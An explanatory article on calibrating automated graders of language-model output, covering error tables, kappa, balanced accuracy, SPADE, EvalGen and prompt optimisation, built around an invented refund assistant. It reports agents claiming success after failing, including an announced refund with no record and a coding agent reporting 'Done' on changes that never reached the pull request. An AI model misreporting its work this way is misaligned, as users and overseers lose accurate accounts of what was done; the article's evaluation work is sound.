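# Calibrating automated graders of language-model output against labelled examples

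## What a grader is and how its errors are counted

A grader is any code, language model or person that gives a verdict on an output. Used alone, the word usually means an automated grader, and the output is usually text or other work from a language model. Developers use graders to compare two versions of a system and to decide whether a software change can ship. Companies also use them to block a model's bad answers before customers see them. These uses depend on how often the verdicts are right. To find out, people label a sample of outputs acceptable or unacceptable, run the grader on the same sample and compare its verdicts with the labels. Calibration is this comparison and any adjustment that follows from it.

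A program can grade multiple-choice answers by checking each one against a key. Open-ended output is harder to grade because many different answers can be right. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs from high-school students. Two pieces of feedback can both help the student while sharing hardly a word, so experts had to label each item by hand. Labelling about 5,000 items from five models took an estimated 200 person-hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per item. At that pace, one person would need a working week to label 1,000 outputs, and the labelling would have to be repeated for every new version of the model.

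Older automatic scores avoid the labour by counting how many words an output shares with a reference answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, point out that such scores measure similarity of wording and are a poor measure of medical correctness. The same problem arises in much simpler settings, where one wrong number can spoil an otherwise perfect reply.

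### A refund assistant

Take an invented shop whose policy gives customers a full refund within 30 days of delivery. The shop has an early version of an assistant, a language model that drafts replies to refund requests for staff to send. The 30-day limit is a domain rule, meaning a requirement that comes from a field, an organisation or a law. A customer writes that her headphones arrived 20 days ago and that she wants her money back. Three possible drafts, with the labels that the head of customer service would give them:

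| Draft | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your headphones arrived 20 days ago, so you are within our 30-day refund period. Send them back with the attached label and we will refund the full price." | Positive example | Applies the current policy correctly |
| "There's no hurry: you have 60 days from delivery to return the headphones, and we will refund the full price." | Negative example | Promises a period that the shop does not offer |
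| "I'm sorry, but our refund period is 14 days from delivery, so we can't take the headphones back." | Negative example | Applies a 14-day policy that the shop has since replaced |

The 60-day draft would probably please this customer, who gets her refund either way. It harms her later, when she relies on it and waits until day 45 to ask for another refund. The 14-day draft is polite and consistent with itself, and it was correct until the shop changed its rule, so a grader could not find the mistake by reading the draft alone. The grader also needs the current policy, which only the shop can confirm.

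### Code, models and people

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. A code grader for the shop might search each draft for a number of days and fail any draft where the number isn't 30. It is fast and cheap, and it gives the same verdict every time, but it fails a draft that spells out "thirty days" unless the programmer allowed for that. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) documents a real error of this sort. A customer asked an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a booking system) to cancel two reservations and add up the cost of the others. The agent did everything correctly and answered 708 dollars. The code grader required the string "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel, so it failed a run that expert reviewers passed.

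A model grader is a language model that receives the draft, the policy and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns pass or fail. Many papers call it an LLM judge. It can handle "thirty days", or a reply that states the right rule in words nobody anticipated. But nobody knows how far to trust it until they have measured it against people's labels, and the result depends on the model, the task and the wording of the rubric.

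Human graders who know the field supply the labels that code and model graders are measured against. They are slow and expensive, as the 200 hours above suggest. Anthropic recommends using code where it can do the job, models where the task needs flexibility, and people sparingly, mainly to validate the other two.

### Outcome and transcript

A grader also has to look at the right thing. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, including everything the agent wrote and every tool it used, from the outcome, which is the final state after the run. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refund assistant only writes drafts, so the draft is the outcome. If the shop later lets it issue refunds, the outcome will be the payment, and someone will have to check whether a message saying "I have refunded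 you" is true.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs, 48% of failed retail runs and 3% of failed telecom runs. In one case, it announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of. The telecom figure may be lower because the simulated customer could check the state independently, though Advani cautions that one such domain can't settle the cause.

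Coding agents do the same. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The pull request that the user had asked it to update tracked a different branch, so it never received the changes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

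One remedy is to ignore what the agent wrote. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has code compare the final database with a target state, under explicit rules such as refund policies (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared this kind of check with a model grader that reads the transcript. Over 2,160 episodes, the model grader agreed with itself on a second reading 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which uses the final database state and a list of required actions, only 56.2% of the time. In one episode, the agent made a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, but the conversation ended pleasantly and the model grader passed the agent.

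So a grader can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. But the database check requires someone to write down the correct final state of every task in advance, and a live service usually has no such record.

### The error table

Suppose the refund assistant has written 1,000 drafts. Qualified staff have labelled all of them, and a model grader has given its verdict on each.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
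|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, according to staff | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to staff | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the true share of acceptable drafts, is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable drafts that the grader passes (360 / 400 = 0.9), and specificity is the share of unacceptable drafts that it fails (420 / 600 = 0.7). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates in its worked example. The grader's errors are 180 false passes, which are unacceptable drafts it passed, and 40 false fails, which are acceptable drafts it failed. Because false passes outnumber false fails, the grader passes 54% of drafts when only 40% are acceptable. A simple formula can correct this error once sensitivity and specificity are known.

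A false-pass rate depends on its denominator. The 180 false passes are 18% of all drafts, 30% of the unacceptable drafts and a third of the drafts the grader passed, and a writer could reasonably call any of these the false-pass rate. Im reports a rate of 39.9% for the model grader on task correctness, as a share of all episodes. Only about 43% of episodes were failures by the human labels, so the grader passed roughly 92% of the failures (39.9/43), which puts its specificity near 0.08. A reader who took 39.9% for the share of failures that the grader passed would think it far better than it was.

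### Agreement and kappa

The most common summary is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and people give the same verdict. In the table it is (360 + 420) / 1,000 = 78%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that failed every draft without reading it would have a sensitivity of zero but still reach 60% by agreeing with staff on all 600 unacceptable drafts.

Cohen's kappa allows for this. Its formula is

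κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is, as *AdversaBench* (2026) explains it, the agreement to expect if both parties voted independently, each at its own usual rate. Staff accept 40% of drafts and the grader passes 54%. By chance alone both would say yes on 0.40 × 0.54 = 0.216 of the drafts and both would say no on 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.276, so Pₑ is 0.492. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492), or about 0.57. For the grader that fails everything, Pₑ is 0.60, the same as its observed agreement, and kappa is 0.

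Real graders are sometimes less accurate than a constant answer. Im tested four automated graders on whether an agent had complied with company policy, and each agreed with the human labels on between 60% and 67% of episodes, after weighting. Answering "compliant" every time would have scored 69%.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be modest. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders in *Reliability without Validity*. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better, kappa averaged about ten points below raw agreement. GPT-4o had 88% agreement and a kappa of about 0.75. Their headline gap is much larger, 33 to 41 points on another benchmark, MT-Bench. But the agreement figure there excludes ties and kappa apparently includes them, so part of that gap comes from comparing two different sets of cases.

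Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) criticise kappa in *Balanced Accuracy* because it changes with the base rate. If the refund assistant improves until 900 of 1,000 drafts are acceptable, the same grader passes 810 of the 900 and fails 70 of the other 100. Raw agreement rises to 88% while kappa falls to about 0.47, although the grader is exactly as good as before. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.8 both before and after the assistant improves, and 0.5 for the grader that fails everything. Balanced accuracy is a sensible measure for choosing between graders with a single number, but a shop that is more worried about false promises than delayed replies should still look at sensitivity and specificity separately.

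Kappa is hard to interpret when defects are very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, several model graders had kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement with human annotators. The paper's explanation is that some types of violation almost never occurred, which pushes Pₑ towards 1 and lets a few disagreements dominate the result. This is correct but incomplete, because kappa is negative only when a grader flags a smaller share of the real violations than of the runs without violations. A negative value therefore still means that the grader has given no evidence that it can find violations, though it had few chances to do so.

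Neither agreement nor kappa shows which way a grader errs. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares two model graders of financial answers that agreed with a human on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts. One tended to reject answers that the human accepted and the other to accept answers that the human rejected, so they would behave very differently if their verdicts decided what customers see. Other graders were more one-sided. Most of the models that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. This did not show in their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The grader in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), which judged attempts to reconcile two conflicting edits to a program, made no false passes on 292 cases but recognised only 64.6% of the acceptable ones.

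All these figures treat people's labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either don't disagree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. That assumption isn't always safe. Im had two annotators judge compliance using the same policy documents, and they agreed in 74% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.31, even after meeting to align their criteria. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that when labels contain errors, the measured sensitivity describes agreement with the annotator, which may differ from agreement with the truth.

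### Why the table needs both kinds of example

Sensitivity depends only on the upper row of the error table, and specificity only on the lower row. We could not learn from a thousand positive examples whether the grader catches the 60-day promise. The calibration set, which is the set of labelled examples reserved for estimating these rates, therefore needs enough positive examples to estimate sensitivity and enough negative examples to estimate specificity. These examples are kept separate from the ones used to write or tune the grader.

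A second test in the merge-conflict study shows how easily a labelled set can have too few examples of one class. On 20 cases that people had labelled separately, a grader was right 85% of the time and recognised 15 of the 16 acceptable outputs. It also passed two of the four unacceptable outputs, so its specificity on that sample was 50%, but four cases are too few to tell us much. Collot and colleagues say such sets are common because bad outputs may be rare and expensive to collect, and because nobody knows the labels while assembling the set. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because once 90% of the shop's drafts are acceptable, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten unacceptable ones.

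### Two words that mislead

In statistics and machine learning, calibration has a second meaning: whether stated confidence matches frequency. Of the drafts that a grader calls 80% likely to be acceptable, about 80% should turn out to be. A grader that gave each of the 1,000 drafts a 40% chance of being acceptable would be perfectly calibrated in this sense, because 40% of them are acceptable, but it would be useless for telling good drafts from bad. Li and colleagues use the word in a third way, for procedures that reduce predictable biases, such as swapping the order of two answers before asking which is better.

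"Positive" causes more practical confusion, because the positive in the refund table is an acceptable draft, while teams that look for defects often call a detected defect the positive. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), on graders that decide whether a model has produced harmful text, reports a recall of 0.974 for a purpose-built classifier and of 0.06 to 0.65 for three prompted language models. Recall is another name for sensitivity, but the positives here are harmful outputs, so the figures are shares of bad outputs caught, which is specificity in the refund table.

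Collot and colleagues note that swapping the positive and negative labels swaps sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can convert between the two conventions. Precision, the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right, is harder to convert. On the same thousand drafts, the refund grader's precision is 360 / 540, or 67%, if acceptable drafts are the positives, and 420 / 460, or 91%, if defects are. The meaning of "false positive" also changes, from a bad draft that the grader passed to a good one that it failed. "False pass" and "false fail" mean the same under both conventions.

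## How graders are built from rules and labelled examples

Teams that build a grader usually first collect outputs that went wrong, then ask qualified people to label them along with some good ones, and write down the criteria behind the labels. Next, they assign each criterion to code or a model, tune the grader on some of the labels and measure it on others. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) warn that evaluation tools push people towards generic metrics and full automation before anyone has looked at the data, mistakes they say they have seen while helping more than 50 companies. A generic "helpfulness" score would probably approve the refund assistant's promise of 60 days.

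### Where the examples come from

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. These can come from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers already run by hand before each release. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up even on a few tasks.

Those tasks test the agent, and measuring a grader's error rates takes more examples. In *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions on skills.sh, Husain and Shankar recommend having a domain expert label about 100 outputs per type of failure. About half should be acceptable and half unacceptable, even if real failures are much rarer.

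Failures from production are realistic, but Anthropic notes that user reports are sparse and lean towards severe problems. A customer who trusted the refund shop's 60-day promise and came back on day 45 will complain, but one who read that the limit was 14 days and gave up may never do so. To find the second error, staff have to read drafts that nobody complained about.

Positive examples can come from reference solutions, which are known working outputs that pass every grader. Anthropic recommends writing one for each task to prove that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. It considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the shop's head of customer service and her deputy disagree about a draft, they should settle the rule before anyone writes a grader for it.

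A third source is deliberate damage, such as changing "30-day" to "60-day" or "from delivery" to "from purchase" in an acceptable draft. This takes little effort, and the label is known in advance. But damaged drafts contain only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so a grader might catch all of them and still miss the errors that the assistant really makes. The shop should therefore report the grader's results on damaged drafts and real failures separately.

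Damaged drafts are useful mainly because they are near misses. If every negative example were rude or off topic, a grader could reject them all by judging only tone and topic, and it would still pass the polite draft that promises 60 days. To tell apart two drafts that differ only in the number of days, the grader has to check that number.

Near misses also improve the written rule. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) is a guide to an Anthropic feature in which a grader can send an agent's work back for revision. In one example, an agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric required a charging company's net profit or loss, cited to its annual or quarterly report on the website of the SEC, the US securities regulator. The agent first cited a news article. It then found a press release that the company had filed on the SEC's site, but the grader rejected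 it. An author who had seen only the news article might have written "cite the SEC website", and the press release would have passed.

The examples also need to include both cases where the model should do something and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built an evaluation of web search for its chatbot, it included questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic says that getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

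For the shop, this means collecting drafts for customers on day 45 as well as day 20. A polite refusal on day 45 is a positive example, and a full refund on day 45 is a negative one if the policy allows no exceptions. Without these cases, a grader that passes every draft offering a refund and fails every refusal could appear very accurate.

### Writing criteria that a grader can check

The labels record which drafts are acceptable, and the rubric has to state the reasons. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same feature, warns that vague criteria produce noisy verdicts. The table shows its example of a better criterion, a criterion from Nowicki and Bhat about demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak power use), and a criterion for the shop.

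| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| The data looks good | The file has a price column that contains numbers |
| The brief covers demand charges | The section on demand charges gives a price per kilowatt or a share of operating cost |
| The draft follows our refund policy | Any refund period in the draft is 30 days, counted from delivery |

Nowicki and Bhat write that the "default failure mode is a grader that approves everything." Given a vague rule, a model grader can confirm that a brief contains a paragraph about demand charges without opening any sources. They advise requiring the grader to produce evidence, such as a page it fetched or a line it can point to, before it passes anything. They support this advice with a demonstration run rather than a measured comparison, but it is consistent with the leniency that Jain and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. Switching to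 a more highly rated model may not help. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of that study, reports that a high Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons between models, did not predict high specificity.

Even Anthropic's sample rubric for a spreadsheet that values a company from its forecast cash flows contains vague wording. One line requires that long-run growth not exceed the growth of the economy, which a grader can check. Another requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable", but two graders could easily disagree about what is "reasonable".

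People who don't know where to begin can give a model a known-good example, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria. Both Anthropic documents recommend this over writing criteria from scratch, though neither gives figures to support the advice. Accidental features of the example may become requirements. If the shop's example mentions an attached returns label, the model may propose that every draft must mention one, including refusals. A few negative examples and a second good example that looks different would expose most such mistakes.

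Anthropic also recommends a separate model grader for each dimension of quality. The shop would use one for the refund period and another for tone, so that a warm tone can't make up for a wrong refund period. Anthropic also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't have to invent a reason for passing or failing a reply. The shop must then decide how to count these answers. If it drops them from the error table, the grader will look better than it is, because the dropped cases are probably the hard ones.

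Finally, a rubric should list what to ignore. Nowicki and Bhat found that without such a list, graders get distracted by style, old problems and requests outside the task. They also suggest naming the shortcuts an agent might take. Their own rubric forbids accepting a copy of a dead web page, because an agent could otherwise pass by substituting a copy from elsewhere. They prefer describing what counts as proof to prescribing a command, because if the command is unavailable, the check is skipped without warning.

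### One refund criterion as code and as a prompt

The shop's criterion could go to either code or a model, because the number of days is definite but a draft can express it in many ways. As code, it could look like this:

```python
import re

POLICY_DAYS = 30   # confirmed by the head of customer service

def refund_period(draft):
    text = draft.lower().replace("thirty", "30")
    # find "30 days" or "30-day", but skip "20 days ago"
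    found = re.findall(r"(\d+)[ -]days?\b(?! ago)", text)
    if not found:
        return "unknown"
    if all(int(n) == POLICY_DAYS for n in found):
        return "pass"
    return "fail"
```

This function gives the right verdict on all three drafts in the refund table, but it also makes predictable mistakes. "You will have your money within 5 days" is a false fail, because the function treats the 5 as a refund period. "You have 30 days from the date of purchase" is a false pass, because it has the right number but the wrong starting point. For "You have two months", the function returns unknown.

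The same criterion as a prompt for a model grader:

```text
Check one thing: whether any refund period in the draft
matches the policy.

Policy: full refund within 30 days of delivery.

1. Copy out every sentence that states or implies how long
   the customer has to ask for a refund.
2. For each sentence, write the number of days and the event
   from which they count.
3. Answer FAIL if any of these differs from the policy.
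   Answer PASS if they all match, or if the draft gives no period.
   Answer UNKNOWN if the wording does not let you tell.

Ignore tone, spelling, length and how soon the money will arrive.
```

The prompt should handle "two months" and the purchase date, and steps 1 and 2 leave a record that a person can check. But a model may skip or misread a sentence. It makes sense to run the code first and send the model the cases the code can't decide.

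Code graders seem to need calibration too, although *Validate Evaluator* excludes them on the grounds that code is deterministic and ordinary unit tests are enough. Programmers write unit tests for the phrasings they have thought of, and code graders usually fail on the others. The function above would pass any unit test its author was likely to write. Running it on the labelled drafts takes almost no effort and would reveal the false fails about payment times.

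### Why tuning examples flatter the grader

Suppose the shop tests ten versions of the prompt on the same 50 labelled drafts. Each version would be right 80% of the time in the long run, but on 50 drafts some will score higher by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. The shop picks that version and reports 88% accuracy, but it should expect only 80% on next month's drafts.

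Testing a grader on the labelled drafts used to build it is even more misleading if those drafts are in its prompt as examples. If the prompt includes the 60-day draft marked unacceptable, the grader only needs to copy that label. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, describes this as the judge memorising answers, and recommends partitioning the data to see how well the grader does on unfamiliar outputs.

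*Validate Evaluator* divides the labels into three parts:

- 10 to 20% for training, as a source of examples for the prompt
- 40 to 45% for development, where the team revises the grader until sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%
- 40 to 45% for the final test, which the team runs once

The last part is the calibration set. If the shop dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and runs the test again, that part has become tuning data and the shop needs new labels. A damaged draft should also go into the same part as its original. Otherwise the grader may be tested on a near copy of a draft already used to tune it.

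With 100 labels, the final test contains only about 22 unacceptable outputs. If the grader catches 20 of them, its measured specificity is 91%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 99%. Splitting the labels removes the upward bias from this estimate, but the estimate is still very uncertain because the test set is small.

### SPADE

Developers often record many of their criteria unintentionally, by adding an instruction to a model's prompt when its output disappoints them. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives checks on the output from these revisions. In its running example, a developer asks a model to explain why a user should watch a film. In later versions of the prompt, the developer tells the model to be concise, then to stay within 100 words, then not to mention the user's race, and each change suggests something to check.

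SPADE compares each version of the prompt with the previous one and asks GPT-4 which criteria the change implies. GPT-4 then writes a Python function for each criterion, and the function may ask a language model a yes-or-no question. The functions vary in quality. For instructions such as "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote functions that searched the output for the word "unrelated", although an answer can include unrelated ideas without using that word.

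A few revisions can yield more than 50 candidate checks, many of them redundant or wrong, so SPADE uses labelled outputs to choose among them. It counts an output as acceptable only if the output passes every chosen check, so checks that each wrongly fail few acceptable outputs can together fail many. If 20 checks each wrongly fail 3% of acceptable outputs, and do so independently, together they fail 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). In the worst case, where no two checks fail the same output, the rates add up to 60%. On an application that suggests outfits, 67 checks each passed a filter that drops any check wrongly failing more than 25% of acceptable outputs, but together they failed 88% of the acceptable outputs.

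The same arithmetic applies to any long rubric where an output has to meet every criterion, including one that people wrote by hand.

SPADE therefore evaluates whole sets of checks, looking for the smallest set that catches at least 60% of the unacceptable outputs and wrongly fails at most 25% of the acceptable ones. This is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which each check is either in or out, and the solver needed about a second or less for each application. One version is also meant to keep checks for failures missing from the labelled sample. It drops a check without penalty only if another chosen check would catch everything that it catches. GPT-4 identifies these pairs of checks, and two authors who verified its proposals found about 82% correct.

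They tested this on nine applications with about 75 labelled examples each. On average, the simple filter failed about 32% of acceptable outputs and SPADE about 10%. The paper describes this as a 21% reduction in false failures, but the drop is 21 percentage points, or two thirds. SPADE caught about 93% of unacceptable outputs, down from nearly 100% with the simple filter.

These figures come from the same labels that SPADE used to choose the checks, so they overstate the checks' accuracy, as just described. Shankar and colleagues leave the accuracy of such estimates on small samples to future work. Their email application shows another danger. The version of SPADE that relies only on labelled failures chose a single check, which caught all 55 unacceptable emails without failing an acceptable one. Most of the bad emails apparently lacked an invitation to contact the company. Despite the perfect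 score, a company that used this grader would have no protection against any other defect.

### EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, which uses a method similar to SPADE's but adds a step in which the user reviews the criteria. GPT-4 proposes criteria from the prompt, and the user edits them, deletes some and adds others. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as grader prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches these marks.

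It ranks candidates by two rates. Coverage is the share of unacceptable outputs that a check, or at least one check in a set, fails. That is specificity. The false failure rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it fails, or one minus sensitivity. EvalGen combines them in a score called alignment:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

where FFR is the false failure rate. The grader in the refund error table has a coverage of 0.7 and an FFR of 0.1, so its alignment is 0.79. A grader that fails everything has a coverage of 1 and an FFR of 1, so its alignment is 0. The paper calls this measure the F1 score, but F1 combines recall with precision, and alignment is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity.

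A single thumbs up or down gives limited information about each criterion. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs up meets every criterion, so it lowers the rank of any candidate check that fails that output. A thumbs down doesn't show which criterion the output broke, so even a perfect word-count check will seem to have poor coverage if most of the bad outputs are bad for other reasons. Users can explain a thumbs down in words, which helps, but EvalGen still ranks the checks by the thumbs.

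EvalGen also chooses which outputs the user sees. It gives each output a suspicion score by adding up the pass rates of the checks it fails, so failing a check that most outputs pass raises the score a lot, while failing one that rejects everything adds nothing. EvalGen then alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, which is meant to collect both good and bad examples. In tests with 16 graded outputs, random selection gave very uneven results over ten trials, while every selection rule based on the score gave higher alignment.

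The team compared EvalGen with SPADE on two applications before the user study, in which practitioners changed their criteria as they graded. One application extracted information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients and was supposed to leave out personal details. The other wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two authors labelled every output.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
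|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks chosen | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage (specificity) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer checks, and it used only 16 labels per application, while SPADE used all the labels. To check product descriptions for negative remarks, SPADE used code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used a model grader.

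It is hard to say how much of this is due to the algorithm. The team wrote the criteria for EvalGen, and two of its members had labelled every output, so EvalGen started with information that SPADE lacked. The result therefore supports human involvement in choosing criteria more than it supports this way of ranking checks. Both sets of medical checks also missed two thirds of the unacceptable outputs, in a task where a common fault was leaking personal information. The better set of product checks wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The team had wanted to limit false failures to 10%, but SPADE found no workable set of product checks until the team raised the limit to 40%.

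### Optimising a grader's prompt from labels

SPADE and EvalGen choose among finished checks. A team can also keep one model grader and use the labels to improve its prompt, most easily by adding some labelled examples to it. *Who Validates the Validators?* cites work from 2023 that did this, and libraries such as DSPy now automate it. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy to put labelled examples into a grader's prompt, which raised average agreement with human scores on the validation set from 0.80 to 0.86. This evidence is thin, because the set probably had only about 30 questions, judging by the reported averages, and disagreements on one criterion, completeness, fell only from seven to five.

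Teams with access to a model's internals can replace a grader's written instructions with numbers learned from labelled examples. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses this method, called soft prompt tuning, to fit graders to annotators' labels. People can't read the learned numbers as they would a rubric, which is a drawback when someone wants to know why a draft failed.

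The most informative recent test is by Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*. They compare five methods for optimising a grader, which they treat as something a team has to repeat while the grader is in use. Two of the methods search for the best set of labelled examples to include. A third, Rubric Synthesis, changes only the rubric. A stronger model reads some labelled cases and writes twelve rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The grader then scores the same small set of cases with each of the twelve and with the current rubric, and the best one stays. The remaining two, GEPA and SIMBA, have a model study the grader's past attempts. GEPA then rewrites the prompt, while SIMBA adds rules or examples to it.

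The data were e-commerce conversations in German and English that people had scored from 1 to 5. The grader worked through 500 conversation turns in order, with six scheduled rounds of optimisation, and each round could use only turns that the grader had already scored. The results therefore come from unseen cases, which makes them more trustworthy than SPADE's. At turn 214, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of human scores. For one type of change, the table gives the median reduction in error compared with the original prompt:

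| Method and grader model | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis, GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| Rubric Synthesis, Gemma 4 | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| SIMBA, Gemma 4 | 59% | 31% | 51% |
| Choosing examples, Gemma 4 | 40% | 40% | 32% |

Before the change, the rewritten rubrics cut the error by more than half. Immediately afterwards, they did worse than the original, unoptimised prompt. By the end, all the methods were again better than that prompt, though most did not regain their earlier advantage. The rubrics may have been overfitted to the earlier conversations, but Kleinkop and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't establish this. Each figure in the table is based on only three runs.

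This shows a limit of splitting labelled data. If the shop divides last month's drafts at random, the test part resembles the tuning part, so a rubric that is too specialised will still do well on it. Testing on drafts from a later period is more likely to reveal the weakness. It would have caught the problem here, though only after the change had happened.

Using more computation didn't reliably help either. With Gemma 4, the largest version of SIMBA used about 26 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and did no better than the medium version, which used 19 million. Only two of the 23 configurations were good value with both grader models, so a team that changes its grader's model should expect to repeat the comparison.

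Optimising as soon as errors rose worked better than following the schedule. In the most responsive setting, a new round began whenever the average error over the last 20 labelled turns reached 0.4 points. Over the whole run, this lowered the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis. But the experiment supplied a human score for every turn, immediately and without mistakes. If the shop's staff labelled five drafts a week, they would need four weeks to collect 20 labels.

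## Theory: what an imperfect grader does to a score and to a gate

The shop can count its grader's verdicts to estimate what share of the assistant's drafts are acceptable, or it can use them as a gate, sending the drafts that pass and holding back the rest. If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the estimate afterwards. It can't correct the gate's decisions in the same way, because even if it knows that a third of the passed drafts are bad, it doesn't know which ones.

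### From true quality to pass rate

Let θ be the base rate, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The drafts that pass are the acceptable ones that the grader recognises, a share θq₁ of all drafts, and the unacceptable ones that it misses, a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected pass rate is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

For the refund grader this is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.54, which matches the error table.

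The pass rate is a straight line in θ. It starts at 0.3, because this grader would pass 30% of drafts even if every one were unacceptable, and its slope is 0.6. If the shop improves the assistant so that 50% of drafts are acceptable instead of 40%, the pass rate rises only six points, from 54% to 60%. Statisticians call the slope, q₀ + q₁ − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

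A raw score can be too low as well as too high. It equals the true pass rate at θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 75% for the refund grader. Above that point, false fails outnumber false passes, so a true pass rate of 90% gives a raw score of 84%.

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders. It changes the refund grader's 54% to (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40%. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate of −8% if the grader passed only 25% of drafts. That would mean that the sample was unrepresentative by chance or that the estimate of specificity was wrong. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero.

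The same approach works for ratings with more than two levels. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that avoids the extremes of a six-level scale for conference papers. The grader put about 312 of 1,000 papers in "weak accept", where only 250 belonged, and the correction reduced that count to about 265. More levels require more labels, because the correction needs an error rate for every pair of levels and so each level needs enough labelled examples of its own.

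### The margin of error

The shop has to estimate all three quantities in the formula. It gets p from n graded drafts, q₀ from m₀ negative examples and q₁ from m₁ positive examples. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Each term in the square brackets is the contribution of one estimate. All of them are divided by J², so a weak grader magnifies them.

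Suppose the shop has 1,000 graded drafts and 100 labels of each kind. The bracketed term is 0.00115, and dividing it by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0032, so the standard error is 5.6 points. The 95% interval around the corrected 40% is roughly 29% to 51%.

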